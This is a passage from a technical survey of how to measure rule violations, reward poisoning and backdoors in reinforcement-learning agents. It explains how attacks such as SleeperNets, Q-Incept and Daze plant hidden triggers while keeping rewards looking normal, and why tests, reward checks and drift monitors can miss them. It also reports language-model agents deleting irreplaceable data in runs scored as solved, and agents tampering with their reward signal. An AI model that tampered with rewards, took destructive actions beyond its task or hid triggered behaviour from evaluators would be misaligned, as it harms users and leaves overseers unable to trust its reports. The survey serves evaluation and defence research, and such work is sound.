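A robot can deliver every workpiece and still drive through a walkway reserved for people. A success rate would not reflect this violation, and true return would reflect it only if the designers had included a penalty for it. On the small grid, without the penalty of 8 at the forbidden cell, the shortcut would earn 6 and the legal route 2, so an attack that taught the agent to take the shortcut would look like an improvement.

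### A cost kept apart from reward

Safe reinforcement learning trains agents with two signals. The reward r_t measures progress on the task, and the cost c_t, which is never negative, measures rule-breaking. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, whose objective Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, a study of attacks on safe-learning agents, write as

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \kappa.$$

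V_r and V_c are the expected discounted sums of reward and cost, and κ is a limit the designer chooses. Some security papers use "cost" differently. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019), the cost is what the agent tries to minimise, so the attacks studied there correspond to ordinary reward poisoning.

The constraint is weaker than it may seem because it limits only the average cost. An agent that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode and none in the other 99 satisfies a limit of 1. Discounting also reduces the weight of late violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts for only 13% as much as one at the start. Evaluators should therefore add up costs without discounting. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues,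 2026) adds up costs this way.

### Counting violations

In a test of N episodes, let L_i be the length of episode i, n_i the number of steps on which the agent breaks a rule, and C_i the total cost. Four measures follow:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{violations per step} &= \frac{\sum_i n_i}{\sum_i L_i}, & \text{violations per episode} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i,\\
\text{episodes with any violation} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[n_i>0], & \text{mean severity} &= \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i n_i}.
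\end{aligned}$$

Measuring violations per step instead of per episode can reverse a result. Suppose an agent normally finishes in 8 steps with one violation, and after an attack it takes 40 steps and commits two. The rate per step falls from 12.5% to 5%, while violations per episode double. The share of episodes with any violation stays at 100%. If the agent is a robot that does a fixed number of jobs a day, the attack doubles its daily violations. A robot that works non-stop would commit fewer than half as many violations per hour after the attack, but it would also complete only a fifth as many jobs.

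Violations per episode can understate the harm from an attack that cuts episodes short. Fan and colleagues attacked a simulated drone that had to stay inside a boundary while circling. When they doubled the attack strength from 0.05 to 0.10, the mean cost per episode fell from 54.8 to 43.2. The drone had not become safer, because across the full range of strengths tested, its cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%.

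A compliance rate depends as much on what counts as a violation as on the denominator. In the driving simulation used by Fan and colleagues, only speeding counts. Leaving the road or hitting something ends the episode but isn't a violation, so a car that crashes immediately is recorded as having no violations. They report crashes and road departures separately, and a compliance figure for this task means little without them.

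The simulated costs also leave out severity. A step has a cost of 1 if the vehicle is over the limit and 0 otherwise, so a slight excess counts the same as a reckless one, and mean severity is always 1. Measuring severity requires a graded cost, such as metres outside the boundary or the force of a collision.

The mean severity of violations can fall while the total harm grows. If an agent commits one violation of severity 10, and an attack adds nine of severity 1, the mean drops from 10 to 1.9 although the total rises from 10 to 19. Reporting the total and the worst case alongside the mean avoids this problem. The next section covers how many episodes it takes to catch a rare but severe violation.

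The damage from an attack is the increase in any of these measures compared with an agent trained or tested without the attack. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses the rise in expected cost. Guo and colleagues use a yes-or-no test, which an attack passes if it raises the cost to a value above the limit κ. The size of the increase is more informative than this test. With a limit of 25, an attack that raises the cost from 24 to 26 passes, as does one that raises it from 24 to 200, but one that raises it from 1 to 24 fails.

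### Compliance without activity

An agent that does nothing, like the waiting agent of attack B or the vacuum on the hall mat, breaks few rules. Compliance therefore has to be interpreted alongside some measure of activity, such as task success, distance travelled or the number of times the agent was in a situation where it could have broken a rule.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds this problem into a benchmark. The agent moves around a grid of living cells that grow and die by fixed rules, and earns points for creating or removing patterns. Its safety score measures how much it has disturbed other patterns, compared with what would have happened had it never acted. In a level with no randomness, an idle agent causes no disturbance. The benchmark reports the task score and the safety score separately. An agent must complete at least half its task before it can leave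 a level.

Inaction is not always safe. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a driver might let go of the wheel if they judged safety by comparison with doing nothing from that moment on. Doing nothing helps an agent comply with prohibitions, but not with duties such as braking for a pedestrian.

The same trade-off complicates tests of defences. Fan and colleagues tested controllers trained to act consistently when their sensor readings change slightly. On a task where a car drives in circles, one such controller had a mean cost under attack of 0.8, compared with 96.8 for the standard controller. But this training also reduced performance without an attack. On a drone task, for example, return fell from 1,137 to 553. Fan and colleagues sensibly left one defended controller out of their comparison because its return without an attack was close to zero. A drone that barely does its task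 may have a low cost for that reason alone.

### An attacker who can alter the cost

Separating the cost from the reward gives some protection against reward poisoning. To see how much, suppose that entering the forbidden cell in the small grid has a cost of 1 instead of a reward penalty, and that the agent must keep its total cost at zero. The table gives the observed return and, in brackets, the observed cost of each behaviour.

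| Attack | Legal route | Shortcut | Waiting | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 (0) | 6 (1) | −12 (0) | Legal route |
| A: bonus of 5 at forbidden cell | 2 (0) | 11 (1) | −12 (0) | Legal route |
| B: goal reward flipped | −18 (0) | −14 (1) | −12 (0) | Waiting |
| Cost erased at forbidden cell | 2 (0) | 6 (0) | −12 (0) | Shortcut |
| False cost on the legal route | 2 (1) | 6 (1) | −12 (0) | Waiting |

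Attack A no longer works, because no bonus can make the shortcut permissible. Attack B still works, because waiting breaks no rule. The last two attacks leave every reward unchanged. If the attacker erases the cost at the forbidden cell, the agent takes the shortcut on every run and the training log records no violations. If the attacker places a false cost on a cell that every legal route crosses, the agent gives up on the task without breaking any real rule.

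Many safe-learning algorithms enforce the limit by subtracting a penalty, λ times the cost, from the reward. They raise λ while the agent's observed cost is above the limit. The original grid is equivalent to using a fixed λ of 8. Attack A defeats this penalty because the shortcut's advantage has grown from 4 to 9. An adjustable λ would rise past 9 and make the agent prefer the legal route again. But λ adjusts only to the observed cost, so an attacker who erases that cost also stops λ from rising.

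*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) provides a guarantee for learners whose rewards and costs are both corrupted. If the algorithm is given the total corruption C, its lost reward and its constraint violations over T episodes each grow roughly as √T + C. Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000, so, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a total corruption of 100 would add little to the bound, while 100,000 would dominate it. The guarantee limits how much harm an attacker can do with a given amount of corruption, but the agent may still violate its constraints.

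#### When people or models judge compliance

The cost signal is often learned from feedback, which gives an attacker another way to corrupt training. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), people label stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm infers which actions were responsible. Given enough feedback, any error it makes overestimates the true cost, which is the safer direction. This result depends on honest labels, and an attacker who relabels unsafe stretches as safe could presumably make the algorithm underestimate the cost.

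Language-model developers sometimes train a separate cost model to score harmful responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises an earlier cost model for learning partly from comparisons between responses, because a comparison forces the model to give one response a higher cost even when both are harmless. Comparisons also outnumber direct labels, since ten responses produce 45 pairs but only ten labels. The paper gives two examples of safe responses that the earlier model scored as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70, and that its own model scored as safe, at 0.05 and 0.35. The examples were chosen to promote the new model, but they show that two cost models can score the same response differently without any attack.

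Testing the reward model does not replace testing the agent. *RLHFPoison* (2023), a study of poisoned preference data, found that a reward model with higher accuracy on safety comparisons did not necessarily produce a safer language model.

For these reasons, the evaluator needs a record of violations that neither the attacker nor the learner can write to. For the vacuum, this might be a sensor on the nursery door with its own storage. In simulation, the evaluator can save the positions and speeds from each run and apply the rules afterwards. Wainwright and Eckersley give another reason to keep the record out of training. An agent trained on their safety score would learn to protect only the patterns the score covers, so a good score would no longer show that the agent avoids side effects in general.

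### Bad performance or corrupted feedback

When a trained agent breaks rules or earns little reward, the evaluator has to find out whether corrupted feedback was involved or the agent simply learned badly. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated world for studying this. The agent's task is to collect apples, and it receives its reward through two blocks in the same room. The distance between the blocks encodes the reward's value, and the agent can push them or carry them away. There is no outside attacker, so any tampering is the agent's own.

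REALab keeps two measures. True return comes from the simulation's own state, which the agent cannot falsify. Corruption is the difference between the value written to the blocks and the value the agent then reads, which corresponds to the attacker's change δ_t in reward poisoning. Together they separate cases that look alike on return alone:

| | Little corruption | Much corruption |
|---|---|---|
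| **High true return** | Learned the task | Corruption did not affect what mattered |
| **Low true return** | Probably failed to learn | Corrupted feedback may be the cause |

Three kinds of agent behaved differently in this world. One that learned from ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. One that imitated a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone, earning a somewhat lower return than the demonstrator. The third received advice on the value of each action and chose the action with the best immediate advice. It mostly collected apples, but picked up the blocks when going for an apple took it near them. Someone who saw only its return would probably have taken it for a mediocre apple collector.

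Corruption does not prove that an agent is trying to tamper. An agent may knock a block over while exploring, so Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing both measures with a baseline agent's.

For reward poisoning, the corruption measure has to cover all of training, since a check made only at the end would miss attack B. If the agent also learns from a cost signal, corruption of that signal has to be measured throughout training too.

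### What attacks on behaviour have shown

Part of the case for measuring behaviour directly comes from *RAT* (Bai, Liu et al., AAAI 2025), which argues that cumulative reward is too generic to capture safety requirements. For example, an attacker who minimises the reward of a coin-collecting robot will steer it away from the coins, but may never steer it into a bomb.

Their own attack adds small errors to what a fully trained agent observes, without changing its training. The attacker first trains a separate policy to show the desired behaviour, using comparisons between pairs of short clips. In the experiments, a program made these comparisons, always correctly. A second program then learns which errors will make the agent act like that policy.

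The attacks targeted simulated robot arms. In four tasks, the attacker tried to make the arm move an object to within 5 cm of the wrong place and succeeded in 72.5% to 91% of episodes. In four others, the attacker tried to make the arm do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it, and succeeded in 92% to 99%. With the same preference information, an earlier attack, SA-RL, succeeded in 4% to 39.5% of episodes in the first set of tasks and 2% to 63% in the second. When SA-RL received the true reward for the attacker's goal, it did much better on the first set and had a higher success rate than the new attack on one of those tasks, 99% compared with 72.5%.

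These results show that attackers can steer trained agents towards specific behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that reward misses safety failures. Bai and colleagues gave the earlier attacks a reward for the target behaviour too, so the experiment compares ways of reaching a target rather than a behavioural measure with a reward-based one. None of the eight tasks counts collisions or injuries. Bai and colleagues also use average return, the measure they had criticised, to score agents trained to resist attacks.

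Fan and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they report return and safety cost for the same runs. They also attack observations, using an attacker that has no access to the controller and learns from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour. In the driving simulation, the strongest attack reduced the mean return by only 4%, from 256.5 to 246.7, while the mean cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93 speeding steps per episode. On one drone task, where episodes last at most 300 steps, stronger attacks raised both the return, from 829 to 964, and the cost, from 8.7 to 256.

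They repeated the attack on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs and in none of the 20 runs without an attack. The mean cost was 65.2% under attack and 9.0% without it. This cost counts every step after an exit as a violation, which avoids the problem with short episodes, but those steps then dominate the result. Half the attacked runs lasted no more than 93 of the planned 300 steps, and leaving the track at step 93 adds a cost of 69% however well the robot drove beforehand. The exit count is therefore easier to interpret.

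Hosseini, Houti and Qadir (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation on Duckietown Platform*, used two attacks on agents that learned to drive in simulation from camera images. One altered the images, and the other poisoned the rewards. According to Duckietown, a platform for small self-driving robots, the altered images made the robot drive in circles, while the poisoned rewards taught it to drive the wrong way down the road.

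Driving the wrong way is a clear violation, but some compliance measures would miss it. A count of lane departures, for example, might be low because a robot could stay in the middle of a lane while going the wrong way. Duckietown's account describes the behaviour without giving a violation rate, so it shows that reward tampering can cause this failure but not how often.

| Study | What the attacker alters | What it shows about compliance |
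|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Observations of a trained agent | Attackers can induce chosen behaviour, though the tasks count no safety violations |
| Fan and colleagues | Observations of a trained agent | Cost can rise sharply while return hardly changes |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Images in one attack, training rewards in another | Reward tampering can teach an agent to drive the wrong way |

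The strongest numerical results here therefore come from attacks on observations. The grid shows that poisoned rewards can in principle produce violations that are equally well hidden, but whether they do so in practice is still an open question.

### Unsafe actions in solved tasks

Agents also break rules without any attacker, including in runs that count as successes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,518 runs by language-model agents that fixed software, operated computers through a terminal or analysed biological data. In one run that was scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment.

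The audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwriting files, deleting data and damaging databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases. Unsafe actions seem more frequent when counted per run (about 2.6 per 100 runs) than per step (fewer than one per 1,000 steps).

Two language models judged the runs, and between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on the judge. The paper's other counts imply about 1,150 solved runs, so the rate is between 0.3% and 1.2%. A difference that large between judges could easily hide the effect of an attack, or be mistaken for such an effect if the evaluator used different judges for the clean and poisoned agents.

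Rahman and colleagues estimate that a search for suspicious text patterns alone would miss 77% of these actions. The audit itself began with a keyword scan, so this figure presumably refers to a narrower search. Human annotators looking for mistakes in the task had marked 54% of the unsafe steps as correct. Deleting a directory to free space may well be a sound way to finish the task, so a reviewer has to check for harm separately from error.

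None of these agents had poisoned rewards, so a few destructive actions after an attack may have nothing to do with it.

### How often reward-poisoning studies report compliance

Few reward-poisoning papers appear to measure compliance, though nobody seems to have counted them. Wu and colleagues conclude in their survey that researchers evaluate attacks and defences mainly on performance and pay too little attention to safety constraints. Guo and colleagues reviewed backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning and found that most aimed to lower reward and did not address constraint violations. *ANNIE* (2025), which covers attacks on robots more broadly, observes that most studies still rely on success rates.

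Individual papers fit this pattern. Xu et al. and Majadas et al. judged their poisoned agents by task performance. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the attacker's goal as minimizing cumulative reward. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) poisons rewards in seven environments, including Safety Car, a navigation task designed around safety. Even there, the main measures are attack success rate and return without the trigger, as in the other environments.

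Three papers are partial exceptions. Hosseini and colleagues describe what their tampered agent does on the road, and *RLHFPoison* measures the safety of language models after poisoning. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), which poisons recorded driving data, tracks the attacker's intended behaviour separately from reward.

Theoretical work has a similar gap. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) reviews algorithms for learning from corrupted rewards and notes that the work it covers bounds lost reward but does not address constraints. The 2024 guarantee for corrupted costs is an exception.

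Reporting compliance can take little extra work when the task already has rules. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), a study of attacks on driving agents, reports collision rate, success rate and average reward separately. Certificates could also cover compliance. Liu and colleagues use a privacy argument to derive a lower bound on a poisoned agent's return, and the same argument should give an upper bound on its rule violations. With parameters that guarantee half the clean return, an agent that averages one violation per episode after clean training would average at most about two after poisoning, and an agent that averages none would stay close to none.

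## Failures that appear only under a trigger

A tamper-proof record of violations covers only what the agent did during the test. An agent with a backdoor behaves normally until it encounters the trigger, a signal chosen by the attacker, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. The vacuum might clean the flat on every test run but drive into the nursery whenever a particular sticker is on the wall. In tests without the sticker, its true return, task success, episode length and rule compliance would match those of an agent without the backdoor.

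### How rewards can plant a backdoor

During training, the attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the agent's observations and changes the rewards in those cases so that one action, the target action, earns the highest reward. The attacker leaves all or nearly all other rewards unchanged. Because the trigger marks the altered cases, the agent can learn to do its task normally and to take the target action when the trigger is present. Most of these attacks alter observations as well as rewards, so they require more access than the attacks in earlier sections.

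*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to demonstrate triggered failures in deep reinforcement learning agents, using six Atari games. The trigger was a small patch on the screen, and the attacker gave a fixed bonus for the target action and a fixed penalty for any other. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to produce the failure. The poisoned agents played about as well as normal ones until the patch appeared, and then played badly.

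Kiourti and colleagues measured the gap in score between poisoned and normal agents, how often the poisoned agent took the target action, and how many consecutive triggered states it survived before losing a life. They also required the trigger to have little effect on a normally trained agent. Without that check, an evaluator could mistake a weakness common to all agents for a backdoor.

### Attack success rate and clean return

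Later studies mostly use two measures. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, the February 2026 paper that introduced an attack called Daze, give exact definitions. Write π_A for the poisoned policy, a⁺ for the target action and s̃ for state s with the trigger added. When the agent chooses from a list of actions,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\pi_A(a^+ \mid \tilde s)\big],$$

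which is the average probability of the target action across triggered states. When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, an exact match is too much to ask, so the definition allows a tolerance of 0.2:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\lVert a^+ - \pi_A(\tilde s)\rVert_\infty \le 0.2\big]\Big].$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest difference in any one component, so every joint must be within 0.2 of its target. The second measure is clean return, which the paper calls benign return:

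$$\text{clean return} = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V^{\pi_A}(s_0)\big],$$

where s₀ is a starting state of the ordinary task and V is the value under the true reward. The experiments average both measures over 100 episodes and five training runs.

Attack success rate and clean return can each mislead when reported alone. An agent that always takes the target action has an attack success rate of 100%, though any ordinary test would expose it, and an agent with no backdoor has an excellent clean return. Real results come close to both extremes. In a simulated task where a robot crosses an intersection, one attack that Rathbun, Lin and colleagues compared with Daze succeeded 99.8% of the time, but the average clean return was 158.6, against 238.4 for an unpoisoned agent. In a motorway-merging task from an earlier study, another attack preserved the whole clean return but succeeded only 0.2% of the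 time.

The attack success rate also needs a baseline. An agent choosing at random among four actions would take the target action 25% of the time. Under the continuous definition, a robot with three joints whose forces range from −1 to 1 would hit a target of −1 on every joint once in 1,000 random choices. Kiourti and colleagues compared their poisoned agents with a normal agent to provide a baseline. The Daze results include the returns of unpoisoned agents but not how often those agents take the target action.

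An attack can have a high success rate and do little harm. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* points out that in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the player can often stand still for several steps without consequence. A backdoor that makes the agent stand still could therefore succeed every time but lower the score only slightly if the trigger is brief. Conversely, an attack on a robot counts as a failure if one joint misses the target by 0.3, even if the robot falls over. Evaluators should also report true return and rule violations with the trigger present.

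### SleeperNets

A fixed bonus can fail when the target action ruins the rest of the episode, because the agent may earn more by giving up the bonus. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) had the attacker wait until an episode ended and then scale the altered rewards to what the agent went on to earn. They tested this on six tasks with three training runs each. The comparison below is with a version of TrojDRL that, like SleeperNets, does not change the agent's actions. Clean return is a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's return, capped at 100%.

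| Task | Poisoning budget (share of steps) | TrojDRL, attack success | SleeperNets, attack success | SleeperNets, clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Trade BTC (bitcoin trading) | 0.005% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 73.0% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 86.7% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 57.2% | 100% | 99.0% |

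The paper claims poisoning rates below 0.05%, but the budget for three of the six tasks was ten times that. Actual rates could be lower than the budget because the attacker stopped poisoning whenever the agent was already taking the target action every time. They fell to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Trade BTC. SleeperNets ended up with a much lower rate than the other attacks on every task except Highway Merge.

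These results are also the best from several attack settings. In Safety Car, the attack always succeeded at all six settings, but clean return ranged from 73.6% to 96.5% of normal. Even at the best setting, the standard deviation was 25 percentage points. The evidence that the backdoor worked is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it preserved ordinary performance.

### Backdoors within the normal reward range

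Scaling the rewards can produce values that are impossible in the task. Q*bert's rewards range from 0 to 1 in these experiments, but SleeperNets and TrojDRL inserted rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6. The range check discussed earlier would catch these, and many training programs already clip large rewards.

Q-Incept, the attack in *Adversarial Inception*, keeps every altered reward within the range already observed. To make up for the smaller rewards, the attacker also edits the record of the agent's actions so that the target action appears to have led to good outcomes. The paper compares the success rates of the three attacks under the same limit on rewards.

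| Task | Share of steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

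Q-Incept can succeed even when rewards are clipped, so an evaluator who tested only the two older attacks on Frogger could wrongly conclude that clipping had solved the problem. However, Q-Incept had to alter many steps on the harder tasks. In Highway Merge, it altered 10% of steps and still failed more than a third of the time. On CAGE-2, its success rate fell to 30.6% when it altered 0.5% of steps instead of 1%.

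Without the false actions, attack success on CAGE-2 stayed below 5%. Limiting rewards to their normal range therefore seems to restrict an attacker who can alter only rewards and observations, at least on some tasks.

### Measuring return with and without the trigger

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) changed only the rewards in the agent's stored experience. Their triggers were states that a normal agent rarely enters, so the attacker did not need to add anything to the training observations. They trained agents on CartPole, Hopper and Walker2D (a two-legged version of Hopper), repeated each experiment five times, and reported the loss of return instead of an attack success rate. The poison intensity in the table sets how much better the attacker's policy must look than the alternatives.

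| Task | Poison intensity | Return lost with trigger | Return lost without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.25 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| CartPole | 0.5 | 25.7% | 2.3% |
| CartPole | 4 | 70.7% | 0.6% |
| Hopper | 0.25 | 85.0% | 6.7% |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 82.3% | 2.2% |
| Hopper | 4 | 78.5% | 19.4% |
| Walker2D | 0.25 | 71.3% | 4.6% |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 84.9% | 25.6% |
| Walker2D | 4 | 89.2% | 23.9% |

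The losses without the trigger given in the paper's summary, 2.18% for Hopper and 4.59% for Walker2D, come from different intensities. At the intensity that suits Hopper, the Walker2D agent loses a quarter of its clean return, so an ordinary test could reveal that something is wrong. An attacker who could not try several intensities might do worse than the summary suggests.

The study includes the control that Kiourti and colleagues asked for, which tests a normal agent with the trigger. A normal Hopper agent earned 3,449 with the trigger and 3,486 without it, so the trigger alone explains almost none of the damage. But the results do not show how often the poisoned agent took the attacker's chosen action, and they cannot be compared directly with the success rates above.

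In a separate CartPole test, Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured how much attacks changed the rewards in triggered states, squaring each change. The result was 1.64 for their own attack and between 4.0 and 10.0 for three simpler ones. They attribute their attack's lower figure to small changes spread over many ordinary states. Inspecting only the rewards near a suspected trigger would miss part of such an attack.

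### A backdoor with every reward intact

Daze works through the simulator, without the attacker reading or changing the agent's rewards. During training, if the agent doesn't take the target action when the trigger is present, the simulator briefly carries out random actions instead of the agent's own. Random actions usually earn little, so the agent learns from its true rewards that the target action is better.

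With the trigger in 1% of training steps, Daze had an attack success rate of 92.4% on HalfCheetah, 94.1% on Hopper and 98.5% on Reacher, a simulated arm. On four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3% of steps, the rate was between 97.6% and 99.9%. In most tasks, clean return fell slightly or not at all. The largest average loss, 11%, was in a simulated task where a robot carries a ball on a plate. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues also transferred their agents to real robots, which crashed when the trigger was present. The evidence from the real robots is a few recorded runs, without a success rate.

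Comparisons with other attacks need care. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, SleeperNets and TrojDRL succeeded at most 25.6% of the time, but these were versions adapted to continuous actions for the Daze paper. On the Atari games, the clean returns listed for Q-Incept are identical to those *Adversarial Inception* reports at lower poisoning rates, so the attacks may not have had equal poisoning budgets.

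The existence of the attack matters more to an evaluator than its ranking. If the evaluator reruns the designers' original reward code over the whole training log, every reward will match, because each is the correct reward for what happened in the simulator. The attacker's change δ_t is zero at every step, and observed return equals true return, yet the trained agent has a backdoor. Checking the rewards can therefore rule out reward poisoning but not a backdoor.

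The evaluator also has to check whether the agent's actions had the right effects. They could replay the logged actions in a trusted simulator and compare the resulting states. This is harder than checking rewards, because robotics simulators often add random disturbances to prepare agents for the real world, and an attacker's changes could be mistaken for them. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the user can inspect, but acknowledge that inspection can miss problems.

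### How an average hides a rare failure

Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in 1 of every 1,000 episodes and cuts the return from 500 to 0. The mean return is

$$0.999 \times 500 + 0.001 \times 0 = 499.5.$$

A complete failure has lowered the mean by 0.1%. An agent that loses half a point in every episode has the same mean.

The evaluator may also never meet the failure. If a trigger occurs in a share p of episodes, the chance of meeting it at least once in n independent episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

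$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With p = 0.001, this comes to 2,995 episodes.

| Trigger occurs in | Mean return | Chance of meeting it in 100 episodes | Episodes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 episodes | 495 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 499.5 | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 499.95 | 1% | 29,956 |

The same numbers apply to a rare but severe rule violation. A single failure might look like a fluke, and if the violation occurs in 1 in 1,000 episodes, a tester needs about 4,700 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least two.

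Detecting the failure through the mean return takes far more episodes than counting episodes with very low returns. If ordinary returns have a standard deviation of 50, the evaluator needs more than 40,000 episodes to reduce the standard error to 0.25, half the size of the drop in the mean. The evaluator should therefore report the worst episodes alongside the mean.

If 2,995 episodes pass without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 under the test conditions. That bound is little use for predicting the failure rate in deployment if an attacker can show the agent the trigger at will.

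### Searching for an unknown trigger

The calculation assumes that the trigger sometimes occurs by chance, but attackers have good reason to choose one that does not. The theory behind SleeperNets assumes that triggered observations never arise in the ordinary task, and in Safety Car the trigger was a sensor reading that the normal environment could not produce. When the trigger cannot occur by chance, p is zero, and no number of random episodes will reveal the backdoor.

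The main limit of the attack success rate is that calculating it requires knowing which signal to add to the observations and which action to count. Researchers know this because they planted the trigger themselves, but an evaluator who receives a finished agent from someone else does not. The evaluator can measure clean return, but a successful backdoor leaves that almost unchanged.

A guided search can sometimes find the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four moves by an opponent, with ten possible moves each time. Random testing would need 10,000 attempts on average to find it among the 10,000 possible sequences. If each correct move makes the agent play slightly worse, a guided search can find the moves one at a time in at most 40 attempts. If the agent's play doesn't change until the fourth correct move, the search gets no feedback from partly correct sequences and does no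 better than random testing.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree search of this kind, which spends more effort on sequences that have already lowered the agent's return. The method needs a simulator but no access to the agent's parameters or training data. In a contest between two simulated humanoids, it detected the backdoor more than 99% of the time. In the stealthiest cases from a simulated wireless network, it raised the detection rate by more than 61.4 percentage points. When the defence also replaced the agent's actions after recognising a trigger, the humanoid's win rate rose from 35% to 53%.

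The search counts any sequence that leads to a low return as a trigger, so it may also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Running the same sequence against a clean agent would help distinguish these from planted backdoors. The default search would miss a backdoor that does harm without lowering the reward, although Chen and colleagues note that an evaluator can score other outcomes, such as falls or safety violations. Finding a trigger is strong evidence of a problem, but the search can miss rare triggers, as they acknowledge, so failing to find one is much weaker evidence of safety.

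### Monitoring the agent in use

Monitoring continues after deployment, so it can catch a trigger that no test included. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compare the agent's action probabilities with those from clean runs. If p_{t,k} is the probability of action k at step t, and μ_k and σ_k are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs, the drift score is

$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2,$$

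where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The monitor combines the average drift over a run with the share of steps whose drift scores are unusual. It uses neither the trigger nor the reward, so it could detect a backdoor whose rewards look normal.

Yu and colleagues report that backdoored policies differ from clean ones even when no trigger is present, and that their method outperforms earlier defences in both single-agent and multi-agent tasks. Backdoored agents' drift scores were more widely spread than those of clean agents in Breakout, but more tightly clustered in a simulated sumo contest. The monitor therefore needs a separate design for contests between agents.

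False alarms limit how useful the monitor is for rare triggers. It raises an alarm when a run scores above the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs will set it off. If 1 run in 1,000 contains a trigger and the monitor catches every one, it will still raise about 50 false alarms for each real one. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but might miss some attacks.

The monitor also requires clean runs of the same task for comparison. Someone who trained an agent in a simulator altered by Daze may have none, because the attacker controls the simulator that would produce them.

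## When a good score does not show robustness

An agent with a backdoor passes its test because the trigger never appears. Agents can also score well after reward poisoning for reasons unrelated to triggers. The attack may have been too weak to harm any agent. In offline learning, the recorded behaviour may have been so good that the rewards hardly mattered. A language model may have had the tested ability before reinforcement learning began. The score is accurate in all these cases, but it would be a mistake to credit it to the learning algorithm or its defence. Detecting these cases takes a further experiment.

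### Attacks too weak to matter

Xu and colleagues warn that testing against weak attacks can give "a false sense of security". Their example is an earlier learning algorithm that was proven robust on simplified tasks. Its designers also tested it in deep reinforcement learning, against an attack that reversed the sign of every reward.

An agent can score well under sign reversal without being robust, because the attacker soon reaches its limit on attacked steps. In the Hopper experiments, that limit was 1% of steps, so the attack ended after the first 6,000 and the agent trained on true rewards for the other 594,000. SAC, an algorithm with no defence, scored 3,521 under this attack and 3,496 without it. Action evasion cut its score to 2,220 within the same limit.

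An evaluator who tried only sign reversal would have called SAC fully robust, so surviving sign reversal is poor evidence that a defence works. The comparison does not prove that the earlier defence fails, because Xu and colleagues ran it on ordinary algorithms.

### A defence trained against its attackers

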